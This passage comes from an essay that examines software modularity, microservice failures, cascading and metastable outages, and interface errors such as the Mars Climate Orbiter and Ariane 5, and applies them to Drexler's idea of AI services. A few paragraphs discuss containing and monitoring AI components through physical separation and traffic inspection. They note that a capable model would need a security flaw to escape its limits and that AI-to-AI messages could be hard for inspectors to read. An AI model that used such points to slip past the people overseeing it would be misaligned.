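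Parnas also noticed that his two ways of dividing the program could produce identical running code. Modules help the people who write and change the code, and the computer doesn't have to keep them apart. He warned that the division he favored could run slowly if modules constantly called each other. To avoid this, he proposed a tool that would combine the code from separately written modules before it ran.

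### From one program to many services

A monolith is a program that a team builds and deploys as one unit. *Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014) describes why teams grow frustrated with monoliths. Even a small change means rebuilding and redeploying everything, and a team that needs more capacity for one busy part has to run more copies of the whole program. Modules also tend to become more dependent on each other over the years, because keeping them separate takes a lot of discipline.

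Amazon began moving away from its monolith in 1998, according to *Monoliths are not dinosaurs* (All Things Distributed, 2023) by its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. In the 2000s, many other companies adopted service-oriented architecture, in which programs offer functions to one another over a network. They often connected the programs through an enterprise service bus, a central system that routed messages, translated formats and applied business rules. According to Klein and Wieczorek, these systems failed because their rigid translation rules broke whenever a connected program changed.

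Microservices still communicate over a network, but they moved the logic from the middleware connecting services into the services themselves. Lewis and Fowler describe them as small services that each run in their own process and can be deployed independently. A team can release its service without waiting for others, write it in whatever language suits it and add computing power only where there is demand. Programmers also find it harder to bypass the boundaries between services, because they can normally reach another service only through its interface.

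The most obvious drawback of small services is delay. Suppose a network call takes half a millisecond and a service makes 200 of them, one after another, to collect a patient's details. The service waits a tenth of a second for information that a monolith could fetch from its own memory almost instantly. Designers therefore replace many small requests with a few large ones, which are often more awkward to use.

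Splitting a program into services also makes it harder to keep data consistent. With a single database, a hospital can book an appointment and reserve the room in one transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. If two services keep these records in separate databases, the booking may succeed and the reservation fail. Developers have to write code to cancel the booking, and the records don't match until it runs. Lewis and Fowler think businesses can often accept this, as long as fixing the mistakes costs less than the business they would lose by waiting for all the records to match.

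When teams release services separately, they may also run versions that don't work together. *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of more than 100 serious failures during upgrades of eight widely used systems. Interactions between versions caused two-thirds of them. The share among all failures, not just those during upgrades, is probably lower.

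Splitting a program into services can make faults easier or harder to find. Segment's *Why Microservices Work For Us* argued that monitoring tools report on machines and services in much more detail than on functions inside a program, so splitting a program makes its parts easier to monitor. But an engineer tracing one request through twenty services has to piece together twenty sets of records. Lewis and Fowler warned that a bad division only moves complexity into the connections between services, where it is less explicit and harder to control.

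They were cautious about the approach, since few systems were old enough to judge. They also relayed the advice to start with a monolith and split it only when it becomes a problem, because moving code between services is much harder than moving it within one program.

### Three teams that merged their services

The company Segment collects data on what people do in apps and on websites and forwards it to more than a hundred outside tools, such as Google Analytics. At first, all the data waited in one queue. When one tool went down, repeated attempts to reach it delayed deliveries to all the others, so Segment gave each tool its own service and queue.

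This solved the original problem but created another, as Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) explains. The services relied on shared code, and improving that code meant testing and deploying dozens of services. Engineers in a hurry updated only the service they were working on, until every service used a different version of the shared code. Eventually, three full-time engineers spent most of their time just keeping the system running.

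The team merged more than 140 services into one and replaced the separate queues with a new system. It made 32 improvements to the shared code under the old arrangement and 46 a year later. Merging may not explain the whole increase, because the team also changed its tests to replay recorded responses instead of contacting the outside tools. Running all the tests had taken up to an hour and now took milliseconds.

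The merger also weakened fault isolation, so a bug in the code for one tool can now crash deliveries to all of them. Segment had originally split its monolith because fault isolation was limited, according to InfoQ (2020), which reported on a talk by the Segment engineer Alexandra Noonan. Lewis and Fowler had advised merging services that repeatedly have to change together, as Segment's did with every improvement to their shared code.

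Istio manages the traffic between microservices. It places a proxy program beside each service, and a control plane configures the proxies. The control plane was itself a set of microservices until 2020, when Istio's developers combined most of it into one program. They had reviewed the usual reasons for keeping services separate and found that none applied.

The control plane's components were all written in the same language and always released together. One team or person usually ran all of them, and a single feature used most of the computing resources, so there was little to gain from scaling the others separately. Separation also did little for security, because several components had nearly the same power to change the proxies' settings. An attacker could do about the same damage by taking over any one of them.

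Istio's original components were divided along the same lines as the teams that wrote them, as Conway would have expected, but users, who far outnumbered the developers, had to install and maintain them all. The merged program kept the same code and interfaces. Istio's developers said it would be easier to install, upgrade and debug, though they gave no measurements in their announcement. TechTarget counted the redesign among several disruptions for users that year.

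Amazon Prime Video's well-known reversal in 2023 concerned one internal tool, which checks streams for faults such as frozen pictures. In the original version, one service split the video into images and uploaded them to online storage, and the services that looked for faults then downloaded them. The team paid for this traffic and for each step of a coordinating service, which took several steps for every second of video. Marcin Kolny, an engineer quoted in The Stack, wrote that the tool hit a limit at about 5 percent of the expected load.

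The team moved the conversion and the fault detection into one process, where they could share images in memory, and reported that costs fell by 90 percent. When the fault detectors later outgrew a single machine, the team ran several copies of the program, each with different detectors. The original design had divided the program by processing step, which Parnas advised against. But the team merged the parts to avoid the coordinating service's limits and charges and the cost of moving images, not because the code was hard to change.

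The Stack called it an open question whether the result was a monolith or one large microservice. Cockcroft, who pioneered microservices at Netflix, thought critics had missed that the team had built a quick prototype and then optimized it. Vogels thought it was worth trying to combine services that always contribute to the same response, have the same scaling and security needs, and belong to one team.

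These accounts show when merging can be worthwhile, but they are poor evidence of how often it is. The teams that made the changes wrote the accounts, and a reversal makes a better story than a system that nobody needed to change. Segment kept microservices in other parts of its business. Amazon's storage service S3, which held Prime Video's images, has grown from a few microservices in 2006 to more than 300.

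### Deciding on deployment later

Ghemawat and colleagues, a team at Google, argue that microservices wrongly combine the decision of how to divide the code with the decision of where to run it. In their system, programmers write one program made of components with clear interfaces. Separate software determines which components share a process and which run on different machines. When two components share a process, a request between them is an ordinary function call. Otherwise, the system sends the request over the network. This is close to the tool Parnas wanted fifty years earlier.

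A prototype was tested on a demonstration web application with eleven microservices. The application was first rewritten in a single programming language to make the comparison fair. Each version handled 10,000 requests per second.

| Version | Processor cores | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Prototype, components in separate processes | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| Prototype, all components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

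The drop from 78 cores to 28 came mostly from more efficient messages. The system never allows different versions of the program to communicate, so messages can omit the labels that identify each piece of data. The further drop from 28 cores to 9 came from running everything in one process instead of keeping the parts physically separate. Ghemawat and colleagues' headline figures, up to 15 times less delay and 9 times less cost, therefore apply only to the single-process setup.

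A single demonstration application cannot show how much a large business would save. Ghemawat and colleagues accept that some applications need several separate programs, for example because they are too big for one team. Google released the system to the public in 2023, and *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) described it as a way to write a "modular monolith" and deploy it as microservices. Google stopped active development at the end of 2024. It said that few people had adopted the system because they would have had to rewrite large parts of their existing applications.

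### Which kind of division does Drexler need?

Logical modularity concerns how people divide the code and which details of the other parts each part can rely on, while physical separation concerns whether the parts run as separate programs. Segment's merged program runs as one but still has distinct code for each outside tool. A large language model, by contrast, often runs on many processors, but an engineer can't replace the part on one processor with a better part.

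Drexler's claim about competitiveness depends mainly on logical modularity. Developers have to be able to build, test and improve one service without redoing the others, and they can do that whether or not the services share a process. Drexler also argues that structure comes from composing components rather than from partitioning a unitary system. The history of software only partly supports this. Programmers do compose a monolith from smaller pieces, but Amazon and Segment both created services by dividing a system that already worked.

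Oversight requires more than logical boundaries. An inspector can read the interface at a logical boundary, but parts that share a process can often reach each other's data anyway, through a bug or on purpose. Physical separation lets an operator enforce the boundary. Drexler argues that restricting information and resources at a system's boundaries constrains what it can do. A hospital could give a letter-writing service one patient's findings but no database password and no internet connection. Even if the service contained a very capable model, it would have to find a security flaw before it could read anyone else's records.

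Proxies like Istio's let operators inspect traffic between services. They can record each message and refuse unapproved connections without relying on the services' own reports. But separating components adds little protection when they all have similar permissions, as in Istio's own control plane. Inspectors must also be able to understand the messages. The compact messages in Google's prototype can be understood only with the matching version of the program, and rows of numbers exchanged between two AI models would be even harder to follow.

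Some of the pressure to merge services should be weaker for AI, because a millisecond of network delay hardly matters if a model takes several seconds to answer. But each model also has to read the background it needs. If five services each read the same 20,000-word patient record, they process 100,000 words, whereas a single system might read the record once. This gives operators a reason to merge services, similar to the one Prime Video had with images.

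Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to reduce the other drawbacks of separation. AI agents could write and repair the code that connects services, and language models could translate between slightly different formats. Segment's services did much of this translation with hand-written code, for example when one outside tool used a different name for a person's birthday. Differences in meaning are harder to handle. Lewis and Fowler point out that a sales department and a support department may both keep records of "customers" but mean different people. A model that translates between services would also put the intelligence back into the connections between them, where a wrong guess could be hard to notice.

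Drexler's claim that his advice fits the industry's direction is weaker for physical separation. Ghemawat and colleagues surveyed infrastructure teams at Google about why developers split programs, and security was not among the four main reasons, which were performance, fault tolerance, clearer boundaries and flexible releases. Their system also places components according to performance, so it would tend to put two together whenever that is faster, even if a barrier between them would be safer. An operator who wants the barrier has to make it a requirement and pay for the extra computation.

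## How do networks of working services fail together?

Splitting a program into services increases the number of things that have to work at once. Suppose a request needs 100 services that fail independently, and each is up 99.9 percent of the time. All of them are up together only 0.999^100 of the time, or about 90.5 percent. Nearly one request in ten therefore fails, even though each service is down for less than nine hours a year. For 99.9 percent of requests to succeed, each service would have to be up about 99.999 percent of the time, or down for only about five minutes a year.

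The result depends heavily on the services failing independently. If all 100 ran on one machine and went down only when it did, the request would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Shared failures help a request that needs every service, but they make backups useless. Two copies of a service that fail independently are both down about one millionth of the time, while two copies on the same machine always go down together.

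Real services are rarely independent, because they share work and repeatedly request results from each other. When one fails, the load on the others often increases.

### How overload spreads

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its reliability handbook, gives an example with two groups of servers. Group A handles 1,000 requests a second and group B handles 200. If B fails, all 1,200 go to A. If that is more than A can manage, its servers run out of memory or crash, and it successfully handles well under 1,000 requests a second. The software that steers traffic away from failing servers then sends A's requests to a third group, which may fail in the same way. Such a cascading failure can take only a couple of minutes.

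Recovering from a cascading failure requires cutting traffic well below the level that triggered it. Suppose a service works at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because only a few servers are running at any moment and each one that restarts gets far more than its usual share of requests. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second.

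Retries also add load. A program that gets no response in time usually sends the request again, which works well if the fault is brief. But suppose a hospital's appointments page calls a booking service, which calls a records service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database stops responding, one click by a patient can send it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. Engineers call this a retry storm. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives a worse case in which three attempts at each of five layers multiply the load by 243.

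### Failures that outlast their cause

Some systems stay down after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named these metastable failures and described a common pattern. A system is running close enough to its limits to be vulnerable, and a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads it. The overload starts a feedback loop that creates more work or reduces capacity, and the loop continues after the trigger ends.

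Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. A background job briefly cuts its capacity to 600, so a queue builds up until requests start to time out. Senders then try each request three times, so 2,100 requests arrive every second. When the background job ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but this is now less than half the load. The server stays fully busy but does almost no useful work, because most of its answers arrive after the requests have timed out.

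To recover, the server has to keep up even when every request arrives three times. That limits it to about 333 new requests a second, so the operator has to turn away over half the normal traffic until the queue clears. The server can then take all 700 again, because it answers each one at the first attempt. The same hardware can therefore either work normally or stay overloaded at 700 new requests a second.

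Operators could avoid this by keeping the normal load below 333, but two-thirds of the capacity would then sit idle. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues point out in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) that companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because it is much cheaper. In their example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 percent of requests, lets the company serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database suddenly gets ten times as many requests as it can handle.

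Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Engineers' errors, including faulty updates and undetected bugs, triggered about 45 percent of the 21 failures, and bursts of traffic about 35 percent. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. Companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages, so we can't infer from these figures how often a typical system fails this way.

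More recent work tries to predict these failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Senders that get no answer within 9 seconds retry, up to three times. A burst of 20 requests a second for 200 seconds filled the queue, which still had not emptied 600 seconds after the burst ended. With arrivals limited to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly.

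A longer queue can keep a server from recovering after a burst of requests. In a related simulation in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a server could also handle 10 requests a second but normally got only 5, and senders waited 5 seconds for an answer. After a ten-minute burst, the server stayed stuck if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if it could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear, so nearly every answer comes too late. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the server rejects many requests but answers the rest in time.

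*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying faults "sins of composition". In a retry storm, the server and the sender would each recover if the other behaved normally, but slow answers trigger retries, and retries lengthen the server's queue. The paper proves that, in its model, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components in which each can destabilize the next. A cycle alone isn't enough, because the order of work also matters. A server can escape the failure if it keeps retries in a separate queue and answers first attempts before them.

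Testing modules one at a time, which is one of their main attractions, won't reveal the risk of a retry storm, because no single module is faulty. Engineers have to test the combination under heavy load. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, describe predicting these failures as an open problem, and when they wrote, they had simulated no more than three connected services. A large company has hundreds, and CAIS would presumably have many more.

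### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. In October 2025, a fault at its data centers in Northern Virginia disrupted many of its own services and made the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains in detail how the fault spread.

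The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the addresses of machines. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for these addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. The copies work independently in separate locations so that the directory stays up to date even if one fails.

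Each Enactor checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the current one. On the night of October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its older one, which the second Enactor deleted because it was so out of date. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's regional name stopped pointing to any machine. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

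Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. All customers could reach the database again by 2:40, less than three hours after the fault began, but the disruption as a whole lasted another eleven and a half hours.

The next problem was in EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2 keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB fault, the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back in the queue.

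AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the pattern of a metastable failure well. The trigger was gone, but the recovery work itself kept the system from recovering. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14, after trying several other things, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

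By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so EC2 could start new virtual machines but many had no working connection. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, regularly test those machines and remove any that fail. They put some of the new machines into service too early, and healthy machines failed the test, dropped out, passed the next test and came back. This switching overloaded the testing system, and an automatic safeguard then took more capacity out of service.

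At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned that safeguard off, and the healthy machines returned to service. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., and AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, though some customers of its data-analysis service Redshift had to wait until the next morning.

Afterwards, AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove, to test how EC2 recovers its leases, and to restrict incoming work when queues get long. Only the shutdown concerns the original fault. The other changes are meant to stop future faults of any kind from spreading.

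### Are such accidents inevitable?

Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but thought it overstated how new the problem was. Researchers in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar failures. The best-known general theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

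Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators can see what is going wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling.

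Perrow did not think better management could solve this. Complex interactions need people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling needs strict central control, and he thought an organization could not have both. He also warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. In the 1980s they studied what became known as high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which had few serious accidents although their work looked both complex and tightly coupled. On a carrier, orders normally follow rank, but when things get busy the crew defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. If this account is right, an organization can switch between central control and improvisation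 as needed. These organizations also train constantly and encourage people to report their own mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying how the American military handled nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-disasters behind a record that looked excellent. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook what was probably a bear for an intruder climbing a fence, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters.

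Both theories are hard to test. Perrow argued that an accident will happen eventually, so a long safe period doesn't refute his theory. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so it's hard to tell whether the organizations' habits were responsible or whether others with the same habits had done worse.

The AWS outage illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices. Amazon ran three Enactors to make the directory more reliable, but two of them interfered with each other and caused the fault. The health tests and the automatic safeguard then took working machines out of service. But engineers can loosen the coupling between software services much more easily than between the parts of a reactor, and they can practice handling outages without putting lives at risk. I am therefore less pessimistic than Perrow about software, as long as operators do practice.

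### Ways to stop the spread

The simplest remedy for retry storms is backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Programs should also vary the wait at random, or they will all retry at the same moment. Backoff isn't always enough, because the wait usually has an upper limit, and many programs retrying at that limit can still overload a server. The Amazon Builders' Library therefore recommends limiting the number of attempts and, in most cases, retrying at only one layer.

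A retry budget limits the total number of retries. In Google's example, one program can make 60 a minute. If the senders in the earlier example could make only one retry for every ten new requests, the server would get at most 770 requests a second, well below its capacity of 1,000, and would recover by itself. AWS now builds retry limits and randomized backoff into the standard software customers use to call its services, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*.

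A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once too many have failed, and tries again later. The Amazon Builders' Library cautions that a system that suddenly switches behavior in this way is hard to test and may take longer to recover, and it favors limiting retries instead.

The overloaded server can also shed load, which means rejecting some requests as early and with as little work as possible. It may do better to answer the newest requests first, since the people who sent the oldest have probably given up. Or it can give answers that take less computing, as when a search engine looks through only part of its data. Google warns that programs seldom run this emergency code, and that rarely used code often doesn't work.

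Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. It usually means that each group of customers or each region has its own machines. This takes more spare capacity, and a failure can still spread through a forgotten connection. For about an hour and a half during the AWS outage, Redshift customers in every region could not log in with one common type of account, because Redshift looked up user groups in Northern Virginia.

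Most of these remedies are harder to apply when the services belong to different companies. A retry improves one customer's chance of getting an answer but lowers everyone else's, so each customer has a reason to retry more than is good for the group. The owner of the overloaded service can limit what each customer sends but can't redesign their software.

### What changes when the services are AI

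AI services run on ordinary computers and can fail in all these ways. Isaacs and colleagues list an outage at OpenAI among recent metastable failures. In December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and its service for other companies went down for several hours for a reason unrelated to the models. According to OpenAI, a new monitoring program had overloaded the system that manages its servers by sending it too many requests.

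A more distinctive problem comes from using the same thing in many places. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, had an outage after a database change made a settings file for its bot-detection model too large. Cloudflare copied the file to machines across its network, and the software on them crashed when reading it. The failure did not spread from one overloaded machine to another. Having thousands of machines didn't protect the network because they all had the same file.

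AI services that share a general model can all fail when that model does. A hospital that buys from five suppliers could lose all five services at once if the suppliers rent the same model. Products built on OpenAI's models have already stopped working together during outages of OpenAI's service.

Shared mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose three AI services check a prescription and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. If all three use the same model and make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 5 percent of the time, so the second and third checks add expense without reducing errors.

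Systems can make correlated mistakes even when they are developed separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, probably because some cases were difficult for everybody. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, also found correlated errors in a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

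These tests weaken Drexler's argument that services can keep one another in check through competition and criticism, although they use fixed questions and don't measure how often real services fail together. Buying a second model from another company protects well against outages but much less well against mistakes.

The remedies in the previous section mostly react to a missing answer or an error message. A circuit breaker, for example, would count a wrong answer that arrives on time as a success. Suppose a job passes through five AI services that are each up 99.9 percent of the time and each right 95 percent of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes. The job will finish 99.5 percent of the time, but if the mistakes are independent, only about 77 percent of the finished results will be right.

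Networks of working services can fail together without AI. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

The best-known example with AI is a 2023 legal case in which two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The check failed because it used the same model that had produced the citations. In experiments with teams of AI agents, one agent's mistakes have also spread to the others.

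Wrong answers could in principle cause a metastable failure too. Suppose an overloaded AI service saves computation by switching to a smaller model. The smaller model makes more mistakes, so the programs that check its answers reject more of them, and each rejection produces another request. These extra requests would keep the service overloaded after the original burst of traffic had ended, so the switch that engineers added to relieve the overload would prolong it. No operator seems to have reported such a failure yet. Operators could prevent it fairly easily by counting rejected answers against the retry budget, but those who count only timeouts and error messages would miss it.

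## Why do large projects fail where their parts meet?

Services can also fail together when none of them is overloaded or faulty. Suppose a hospital's laboratory service enters 0 for any blood test that hasn't been run yet, and a prescribing service recommends a potassium supplement whenever a patient's potassium level is below 3.5. Both services follow their specifications and pass all their tests. But when a patient's potassium hasn't been measured, the prescribing service treats the 0 as a measured level and recommends a supplement the patient may not need. Too much potassium can stop the heart.

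Neither team broke its specification, but nobody had set a single meaning of 0 for both teams. People who write a specification cover the conditions they think of, and they may rely on something unknown to the people on the other side of the interface. Testing each part against its own specification can't expose this, because the gap is in the specification.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 after a mix-up over units. The orbiter cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver had built the orbiter and monitored it in flight, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it.

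The orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made the wheels build up momentum, and small thrusters had to fire regularly to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong each push was.

A program on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface document required newton-seconds, a metric unit of force multiplied by time, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10. The navigators' software read this as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated the push by a factor of 4.45.

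In this case, one part did violate its specification. The navigators assumed the file followed the interface document, and the board found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end.

The file also had formatting errors, which kept the navigators from using it for the first four months of the flight. They worked instead from emails telling them when the thrusters were firing. Engineers had corrected the format by April 1999, and within a week the navigators could see that the file understated the effect of the firings, but they still did not find the cause. A wrong unit is easier to miss than a wrong format because the file can still be used.

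The navigators could measure the orbiter's speed only along the line between it and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Engineers had dropped a plan to cancel the buildup of momentum by flipping the orbiter daily, without telling the navigators. The orbiter itself calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the result to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison with those data might have revealed the error.

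The last planned course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometers above Mars. Over the following week, the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive as low as 80 kilometers. Calculations after the loss put its actual closest approach at 57 kilometers. The team had discussed an emergency maneuver to raise the path but had not prepared one.

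In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the lab's director, Edward Stone, stressed the failure to catch the error as well as the error itself. The board's eight contributing causes support his point, and include poor training, weak communication between teams and a navigation group that was running three missions at once.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996, although the part that failed did what its specification required. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. Engineers had reused this unit and its software almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

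Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because on earlier rockets this let the crew resume an interrupted countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would use the same software.

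In flight, this function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number always stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, which pushed the number over the limit. The software detected the error, reported it and shut down the processor, as its specification required for any error. The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

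A second failure followed at the interface with the main computer. The failed unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket veered so sharply that it broke apart.

The assumption that horizontal speed would stay within a safe range was at least partly deliberate. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners made this decision jointly. They also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test for it.

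Either of two tests could have exposed the fault. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals from a planned Ariane 5 flight, or the project could have included the real units in its simulations of the whole rocket, as it first intended. In 1992 the project decided to simulate the units in software instead, partly because they should already have passed their own tests. The inquiry board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but thought it risky to assume that separate testing, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had proved the units fit for the new rocket.

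### Can engineers establish safety one part at a time?

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system. Nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what happens there when it closes. Similarly, alignment software that had been harmless on Ariane 4 led to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket when it was reused there.

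Leveson also separates safety from reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires. Engineers can often make hardware more reliable by adding a backup, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, but software doesn't wear out. In *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, a summary of one of her papers, acolyer (2017) reports that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents the software behaved as designed, but the design was unsafe for the system. People who build individual components have little control over how they interact, so Leveson assigns that problem to system engineers.

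NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, ten weeks after the orbiter. Nobody can be certain why, because it sent no data during its descent. According to JPL's review, sensors in the legs most likely gave a brief false signal of touchdown when the legs unfolded. The software would then have stored that signal and shut off the engines when it began checking for a landing, about 40 meters up. The sensors were known to give such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

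The board investigating the orbiter had issued its report three weeks earlier to help protect the lander. It recommended an end-to-end test of the landing procedures. Such a test would have caught this fault only if someone had thought to include the false signals.

Safe systems might still be built from reusable parts, despite Leveson's argument, if each part comes with a statement of its limits. In 1997, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that the Ariane software's interface should have included an explicit condition giving the largest horizontal value the software could accept, so that anybody reusing it would know what to check. The inquiry board also thought every critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. The engineer Ken Garlington objected that a written condition helps only if somebody compares it with the right data, which the project had left out. He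 was right that the condition would not have been enough, but it would have given a reviewer a specific number to ask about.

### Two airliners

Airbus became a single company in 2001, but its French, German, British and Spanish plants had long belonged to separate national firms. The plants built sections of the A380, the company's largest airliner, and shipped them to Toulouse for assembly, where workers found that some wire bundles from Hamburg were too short to connect. Press accounts at the time blamed incompatible versions of the design program CATIA. Hamburg used an older version than Toulouse, and changes did not pass reliably between them.

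In October 2006, Airbus's parent company, EADS, told investors that the A380's delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. Airbus delivered the first aircraft in October 2007, about a year and a half late. EADS emphasized the late introduction of a three-dimensional computer model for the wiring and staff's inexperience with it, rather than the mismatch between programs. Airlines also ordered different cabins, which complicated the wiring. The €4.8 billion is therefore the cost of all these problems, not just the mismatch.

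Boeing gave about fifty main suppliers responsibility for large parts of its 787, often including the detailed design, and hoped to join the finished sections in three days. The first sections arrived in 2007 with missing parts and temporary fasteners. In 2009, tests showed that the joint between the wing and the body needed strengthening, which delayed the first flight by about six months. Airlines began receiving the aircraft in September 2011, more than three years late, and *The Seattle Times* estimated that the program had by then cost over $32 billion.

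That figure includes ordinary development and the production of aircraft Boeing had not yet delivered, so it is a poor measure of what outsourcing cost. Boeing also faced a fastener shortage, a strike of nearly two months and the difficulty of making most of the structure from carbon fiber. But dividing the work did cause some of the trouble. In a 2009 case study, Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman found that some suppliers did not enter accurate and timely information in the online system Boeing used to track their progress, so Boeing learned of delays too late.

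Outside suppliers also made major sections of the 777, Boeing's previous new airliner, but Boeing did more of the detailed design itself and delivered the first one on schedule in 1995. The 777 used more familiar materials, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organization. Airbus's experience shows that common ownership doesn't guarantee that parts will fit.

### How common are interface faults?

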